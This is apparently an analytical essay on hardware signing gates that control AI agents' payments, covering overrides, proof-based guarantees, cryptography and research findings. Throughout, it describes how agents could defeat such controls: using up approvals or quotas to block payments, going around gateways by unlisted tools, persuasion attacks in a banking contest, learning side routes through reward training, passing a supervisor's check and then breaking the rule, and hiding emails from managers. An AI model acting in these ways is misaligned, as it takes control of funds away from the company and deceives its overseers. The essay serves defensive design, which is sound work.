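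Nuclear weapons use a quorum of two. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes an electronic lock that needs two different codes at about the same time, so that no individual can arm a weapon. But if everyone must agree, one absence blocks everything. *MultiChannel and MultiPTLC* (2025) describes this problem in Lightning channels, where two nodes share a record and neither can update it while the other is down. High availability needs at least three nodes. *A Decker-Wattenhofer MultiChannel For Reduced Inter-LSP Trust* (2025) proposes such a group for companies that provide Lightning services, but acknowledges that each company must trust a quorum of the others with its funds.

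A network failure makes the choice harder. *MultiChannel and MultiPTLC* explains that when machines lose contact with each other, a shared record cannot stay both consistent and available. If gates on both sides of a broken connection kept signing, they could sign approval A twice. The smaller side should stop signing, even though its work must then wait until the connection returns.

A *delayed override* takes effect after a waiting period, during which other people can object. *OTS-PC* (2025) uses this kind of delay in a design for payment channels. A party who wants to close the channel signs the number of the latest state, and the other party has a limited time to challenge it. If a later state exists, the challenger can take all the money in the channel. A challenge requires evidence, so nobody can block an honest closure just by objecting. A company's managers usually can't prove that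 an override is wrong, so if an objection alone is enough to cancel one, a single manager could cancel every override. The company could let any manager cancel the first attempt but require two to cancel a repeat.

The waiting period has to be longer than the longest time that all the managers are away at once. Otherwise, an attacker could start the override on the first day of a holiday and complete it before any manager returns. An override with such a long delay is no use in an emergency. The gate also needs a clock that the agent can't move forward.

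*Replacing the device* works when nothing else does, but it is also the most powerful override, because anyone who can persuade the bank to accept a new public key can bypass the old gate and everything recorded in it. The bank should require a quorum for that change and stop accepting the old key at the same moment. If the record is lost, the company should compare its unpaid invoices with the bank's statements before the new gate signs anything. A recovery key should follow Spray and Cooper's advice on entering the unique signal and stay physically separate from the system until somebody needs it, behind a seal that shows whether anyone has used it.

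### Refusal as a weapon

An agent can use the gate's rules to block a payment that the company wants to make. It might deliberately use up a single-use approval on an attempt that will fail, or propose a pointless correction that supersedes a valid approval. It could also make ten permitted payments of 100 dollars in the morning, so that a daily limit of 1,000 dollars blocks an urgent payment in the afternoon. Experiments on agent gates have mostly measured whether agents can get forbidden actions past the gate, so there is little evidence of how often they would try to block permitted ones.

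Several limits help:

- The gate checks everything it can before it consumes an approval, and a request that fails those checks leaves the approval intact.
- A proposed correction has no effect on the current approval until a manager signs the replacement.
- Each agent can use only the approvals assigned to it, and a manager can reassign them.
- Each agent has its own allowance, and the company reserves part of the daily limit for urgent payments.
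- The gate limits how many requests it takes from each agent, so that one agent cannot crowd out the others.

Refused requests should not advance the hardware counter, or an agent could wear out the counter's memory on purpose and the company would need a new device. The gate can instead count refusals in working memory and save a summary now and then.

The policy interface in lightning_signer includes controls on the rate of spending and fees, and maximum numbers of channels and invoices. Such caps protect the signer from overload, but an attacker who fills a quota with worthless entries can keep out real ones. Giving each agent its own cap confines the damage to that agent's work. The interface also distinguishes temporary policy errors from ordinary ones. This distinction is worth copying in a payment gate, because a manager who knows that a limit resets at midnight can wait instead of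 starting an override.

An agent can also block a payment by never requesting it. None of these limits prevents that, so the company needs an alert for approvals that stay unused and a person or another agent that can submit them.

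## Whether the gate holds against an agent that tries to get around it

An agent that never requests a payment may cost the company a late fee. An agent that gets a forbidden payment through can cost it far more, and the case for a hardware gate is that even a capable agent should be unable to do this. Let *E* be an effect that the company forbids, such as paying approval A after B has replaced it. The argument has four premises:

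1. *Mediation.* Every path to *E* passes through the gate, so *E* happens only if the gate signs for it.
2. *Integrity.* The agent cannot forge the gate's signature, alter its program or rewind its memory.
3. *Coverage.* Given true facts, the gate's rule refuses every request that would cause *E*.
4. *Inputs.* The facts and approvals that the gate relies on are true, and the agent cannot shape them.

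Suppose *E* happens anyway. By mediation, the gate signed for it. By integrity, the gate's own program made that decision from its current record. The inputs were true, so by coverage the program must have refused. This is a contradiction, so *E* cannot happen. The premises include nothing about the agent's aims, training or intelligence, so the conclusion holds whatever the agent has learned.

The logic is sound, so an agent that wants *E* has to make a premise false, and here its ability does matter. "Cannot forge" may be true of one model and false of the next. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the chances that each premise fails at some point in the gate's working life, then

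P(*E*) ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub>,

whether or not the failures are independent. Take some invented figures: 2 per cent for mediation, 0.1 for integrity, 1 for coverage and 5 for inputs. The limit is 8.1 per cent. A chip ten times harder to break lowers it to 8.01, while halving the risk from false inputs lowers it to 5.6. Tests with ordinary agents will also make these chances look too small, because an agent that is looking for a way round can try all the premises and needs only one to fail.

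### Paths that appear after installation

Kodathala's agents went around the gateway because their built-in tools were still switched on. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A checking program warns if the agent's software has tools that overlap with the gateway's. A locked network leaves the agent's machine with no route out except through the gateway. A credential broker keeps the passwords on the gateway and inserts them only after it has authorised a call, so a tool that avoids the gateway has no password to use. The broker is the strongest because it works even if nobody has listed the agent's tools correctly.

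Any list of paths also goes out of date. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that obtain accounts, credentials, computing power or helper agents while they work. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The payment, amount and receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A gate that checks only the transaction can't detect the problem, because a harmless computer would have produced the same records. Spending limits don't solve it either. An agent allowed one helper could register four free ones under different names, and refunding the computer returns the money without cancelling the credential.

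Zhu and Wang propose quarantining everything the agent acquires. A trusted program queries the provider about what the new resource can do and compares the answer with the limits on the whole task. The agent then receives only a reference to the resource, never the credential, and each use requires a new single-use permit. If the provider's evidence is missing or unclear, the resource stays quarantined.

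The system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences in the main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, where agents' tool calls could start software containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. However, Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, and their proofs assume complete mediation. The design handles only the kinds of resource described to it in advance. The guarantee does not cover an agent that finds an unanticipated service and reaches it by an uncontrolled route.

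A check in the operating system's kernel can cover tools that nobody listed, because the kernel handles every program's access to files and the network. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for Linux. For each task, a person marks each listed file or folder as allowed, forbidden or "no egress". A program may read a no-egress file but cannot use the network afterwards. The restriction passes to any program it starts and any file it writes, and the agent cannot remove it. The rules are in place before the agent's code starts to run.

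The monitor passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. It made file operations take 12 to 13 per cent longer in a virtual machine and 36 to 62 per cent longer on a physical one. It protects only the files on the list, and it misses some of the ways programs exchange data. It also depends on the kernel being sound, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system Anderson judged too large to examine fully. A kernel monitor is useful for closing paths that a separate signing device cannot observe, but the key and the record of approvals should not be on the same machine.

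For payments, a better reply to the whole objection is to rely on the sink, in this case the bank. If the bank pays from the company's account only with the gate's signature, opening accounts elsewhere doesn't help the agent spend from this one. The company then has to check one bank's rules instead of everything an agent might acquire. Those checks have to cover every way of paying from the account, including cards, direct debits, telephone instructions and the finance director's own login. This reply is much weaker when the aim is to keep a confidential report inside the company, because any outside computer could receive the report. For that, the company has to depend on locked networks and kernel checks.

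### A public contest to fool a banking agent

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, software that compares each tool call with a signed list of the agent's permissions. The clearest evidence that a gate can work independently of the model comes from a contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it should not make.

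| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6 per cent) | 0 |
| Requests that reached the check | 586 | 1,911 |

Under the permissive policy, about a quarter of the attempts failed because the model never requested a transfer. The software allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, and the other seven successes happened before the software was fully connected. Under the restrictive policy, some participants again persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the software refused the transfers and nobody won the prize.

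The zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Uchibeke says the restrictive policy had no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars. A working check would then refuse every transfer, and the agent could do no useful banking. Elsewhere the paper says this policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits. That would be a much better test, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Participants also chose which level to attempt, so the groups may have differed, and most participants used persuasion instead of attacking the software. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system.

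The contest therefore supports the narrow claim that persuading the model does not change what a fixed rule allows. It did not test mediation or integrity. The check runs inside the agent's own framework, and the design assumes that the framework always calls it. The check also evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers can add up to an amount it would block as a single payment. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in the next version.

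Kodathala's comparison is more informative about the gate's inputs. An imitation of the Passport's rules stopped four of nine attacks, while a version that also verified who had sent each instruction stopped all nine. In the other five, a stranger posed as the owner and asked for something that the owner was allowed to do. If a gate identifies the sender from text that an attacker can write, it can apply the right rule to the wrong person. Kodathala built both versions, so the comparison may be biased, but this explanation is convincing.

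A stricter list can also stop agents from doing legitimate work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway used a list of known payees and blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent.

### What an agent learns from refusals

If the four premises hold, what the agent learns does not matter. But no company can be certain that they hold, and training affects how hard an agent will look for cases where they fail.

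In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses what to do. The usual theory assumes that whatever the policy chooses then happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. They added a function

*m*(*a* | π, *s*),

the probability that action *a* actually happens in situation *s* when the agent has policy π. A gate that turns a forbidden request into "do nothing" is one such function. Orseau and Armstrong had shown in 2016 that some learning methods ignore temporary interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt extended the result to any modification of this kind.

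They found that the effect depends on the learning method. *Q-learning* estimates a value for each action as if nobody will modify its later choices, and updates the value of the action that really happened. It therefore learns the policy that would be best without a gate, and has no incentive to avoid one. Other methods, such as evolution strategies, adjust the whole policy to increase the total reward, so they find the policy that is best with the gate in place, which may include avoiding it.

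A small example shows the difference. An agent can pay an invoice by asking the gate, or by a side route that the company has overlooked. The gate refuses 20 per cent of requests because the approvals are out of date, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones. The trainer gives 10 points for every paid invoice and nothing for a refusal. The side route takes extra steps that cost 1 point. The average rewards are

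gate: 0.8 × 10 = 8  side route: 10 − 1 = 9.

Training that maximises reward will teach the agent to use the side route. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to the gate, because it gets one point per invoice for going around it. In general, suppose a payment earns a reward of *R*, the gate refuses a share *q* of payments, and using the side route reduces the reward by *c*. This kind of training then rewards avoiding the gate whenever *c* < *qR*.

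Q-learning behaves differently with the same rewards. When the gate refuses a request, the agent does nothing, so the refusal lowers its estimate for "do nothing". Its estimate for "ask the gate" comes only from the requests that went through, so it is 10, and the agent keeps asking.

Now suppose the trainer gives 10 points only if the bank's record shows the gate's signature, and 5 points if the agent stops after a refusal and reports it. The averages become

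gate: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9  side route: 0 − 1 = −1.

| Training | Gate | Side route | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for any payment; method maximises reward | 8 | 9 | To use the side route |
| Points for any payment; Q-learning | 10 | 9 | To ask the gate |
| Points for signed payments and reported refusals; method maximises reward | 9 | −1 | To ask the gate |

The new reward works even with imperfect checking. If the trainer mistook half of the unsigned payments for signed ones, the side route would still earn only 4. But the reward for stopping should stay below the reward for paying, or an agent could earn just as much by submitting approvals it knew were out of date.

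Langlois and Everitt's experiments used equally simple worlds. In one, a supervisor tested each policy in simulation before letting it act for real. An honest agent would earn 2 points, one that exploited a flaw in the reward could earn 3, and one the supervisor stopped would lose 3. Q-learning openly tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Evolution strategies learned to pass the check and then break the rule. The results were the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure the safer outcome because it reveals the flaw to the supervisor. However, the methods that ignored interference also did not avoid an action that would impair their own later choices.

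#### Why this offers little comfort for current agents

The proof for Q-learning requires training to carry out every action in every situation repeatedly. A gate that never signs a superseded approval makes this impossible, because the agent never observes the result of a payment made on one. If the trainer records a refusal as "asked the gate, got nothing" instead of "did nothing", Q-learning also learns to go elsewhere.

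*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later analysis of how to model agents, redrew Langlois and Everitt's diagram to show that the agent decides without seeing how somebody has modified its action. An agent built on a language model usually does see the refusal, because the software adds the message to the text it reads. Developers also tend to train such agents with methods that make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, so they are closer to the reward maximisers. A company should expect an agent to learn the side route if its training resembled the first row of the table.

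Penalizing an agent when the gate refuses its requests is not enough by itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. An agent trained only to avoid refusals could likewise do best by never asking to pay anything. The lander did land when trained with the paper's method, which penalizes the agent for being stopped and also pushes it towards an earlier policy that already has some skill at the task.

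Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take a more theoretical approach. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. Once it has a good record, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might lead to that loss. When its predicted reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average reward comes to match that of its best mentor, and that its own policy never triggers an event of a certain simple kind before a mentor has done so. A gate's owner would want such a guarantee, but this one applies to a mathematically ideal agent. It also lapses for any event that a mentor has already triggered, so if a mentor once paid a supplier by the side route, the guarantee might no longer cover the agent doing the same.

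*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that an agent may also get worse after a refusal because it saw few refusals in training. If it makes an error on a fraction ε of steps in unfamiliar situations, theory allows errors over *T* steps to grow like *T*<sup>2</sup>ε instead of *T*ε. For ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, that is 4 errors instead of 0.2, ignoring constants. The survey presents this as an untested hypothesis.

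A more helpful refusal can reduce the problem. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on a standard set of customer-service tasks. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and with the guard they made none. When the guard named the broken rule and gave a hint, the agents repeated blocked calls less often than with a bare refusal, and four of the five models completed more tasks. A hint also informs an agent trying to get around the gate, but the message "a later approval has replaced this one" doesn't help it, because the version rule does not depend on secrecy.

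### Breaking into the gate

Recent progress in AI matters most for the gate's integrity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

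Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are less than the 500-dollar payment under approval A.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits in tests on real software and hardware, where the model succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges rated Hard and solved none of those rated Elite.

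Even so, the designer of a gate should assume that a capable agent can take over the computer it runs on. Any quota, registered hash or list of used approvals on that computer would then offer little protection, which is the strongest practical reason to move the record into a separate device. A small device with a few commands gives an attacker much less to exploit than a company network does. AISI's test did not include such a device, so the result is not evidence that one would withstand an attack.

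In simulations where models were not told to attack, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or parts it receives from others, which for a gate include updates.

#### Physical tampering and updates

A software agent can't physically open a gate's enclosure, but a person working for it, knowingly or not, might. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to protect AI chips from such tampering. The design, flexHEG, would put each chip and a small secure processor inside an enclosure with sensors. If the sensors detected a break-in, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip. A battery would keep the sensors working during a power cut.

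A payment gate is easier to protect than flexHEG, because much of flexHEG's difficulty comes from the heat and fast connections of AI chips. Makers have put sensor-protected enclosures around cryptographic processors for over 20 years, and Petrie and colleagues note that companies already sell devices certified at Level 4, the highest level of the US standard for hardware security. They also say it is unclear whether state-backed attackers can defeat the best enclosures. A company protecting ordinary payments can probably accept that uncertainty, but a government relying on a gate to control a rival's AI chips probably can't.

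With self-destruction, a false alarm destroys a working gate, and an attacker who cannot steal the key might settle for destroying the gate by setting off the alarm. Petrie and colleagues therefore want a tolerable rate of false alarms and a response that nobody can trigger on many devices at once. The gate's owner also needs a recovery procedure for a lost device ready before the alarm goes off.

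The update process needs as much protection as the enclosure, because anyone who can replace the gate's program does not have to break into the enclosure. FlexHEG would accept an update only if a quorum of authorised parties had signed it, and FlexHEG's program would be open for inspection. A payment gate should copy both ideas. Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting chip owners return permanently to a basic approved version, so that nobody can force ever stricter rules on them. A payment gate should not allow this, because an older program may contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed, and an agent could persuade someone to reinstall that program and then exploit the flaw.

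#### The mathematics of the signature

An enclosure does not help if the agent can compute a valid signature without the key. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and said that these had always existed in the underlying mathematics. Repairing software or strengthening the enclosure will not remove them. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the US National Security Agency spoke of a "significant threat". In a joint statement, that agency and two other US bodies said that advances in AI do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptographic systems.

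Signatures are easier than secrets to protect against a later break in the cryptography. A thief can copy encrypted data today and read it years later, but a forged payment instruction is useful only while the bank accepts the old key. Once the bank stops accepting that key, breaking it does not endanger future payments. The company has to replace every signature on which the decision depends, including those of the managers and the approval service, because an agent that could forge approval C would not need to forge the gate's signature.

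The label "post-quantum" doesn't guarantee that a replacement is secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, adds that the full attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. This is another reason to keep to NIST's finished standards. For large payments, a gate could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

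### What the agent leaves out

An agent that opposes the gate can also mislead the manager by withholding information. Suppose the supplier sends an email about the new bank account to an inbox the agent manages, and the agent does not pass it on. The manager never records approval B, and the gate signs A on Wednesday. The gate has followed its rule, its memory is intact, and every fact in its record is genuine.

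Companies use agents to read messages and propose actions, so it is hard to keep the agent out of the gate's inputs completely. Even in ContractWarden, a model may suggest which files to restrict. A person must confirm each choice, but Cui and colleagues do not claim that people always choose correctly. The best available remedy is to send important facts to the gate by a second route. The supplier could report account changes to the approval service as well as to the agent, and the gate could require a recent confirmation from the supplier before a payment. Zhu and Wang's system similarly queries the provider, instead of the agent, to find out what a new resource can do.

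Where the inputs or the rule may still be wrong, the company can limit the loss. If the gate never signs for more than $5,000 a day and someone compares the bank's statement with the suppliers' own records every seven days, an agent can misdirect at most $35,000 before that check. This limit holds even if someone approves the wrong payments, but it requires mediation, integrity and a clock that the agent can't change.

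### The dispute over provable hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware and software that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a stated requirement. Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI, but a short, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what a correct proof shows to be impossible. This is the most ambitious form of the four-premise argument, and it relies on proofs rather than testing.

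Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to a physical device only as far as the symbols describe it, which they do approximately. Somebody also has to measure whether the device starts in the state the proof assumes. A buyer can check a proof about a program on any computer, but a proof about a machine is of little use to a buyer who has not inspected the machine. Dickson also thinks the most serious threats from AI involve too much of the physical and social world for anyone to model in this way.

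Tegmark and Omohundro's case has grown stronger in one respect since 2024, because AI systems now find computer-checkable proofs of difficult results, which makes finding a proof a much smaller obstacle. But the cryptography blog warns that a machine-checked proof is useful only if its theorem is worded correctly, and that experts often have to check the wording. For a gate, someone must still define terms such as "the same debt" or "a later approval", and a mistake in those definitions would mean that the proof was valid but covered the wrong rule.

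Dickson makes the stronger case about proofs of large claims, such as the claim that an AI system will never cause serious harm. A gate requires proof of a much smaller claim. Its program has a few rules and a few stored values for each debt, and the proof for Memoir shows that engineers can verify this kind of design. But that proof assumes that nobody opens the chip, which is the kind of assumption that Dickson says no proof can supply. A company could therefore reasonably ask its supplier for a proof of the gate's program, but it would need separate evidence about the enclosure and a way to confirm that the device it received runs the proven program.
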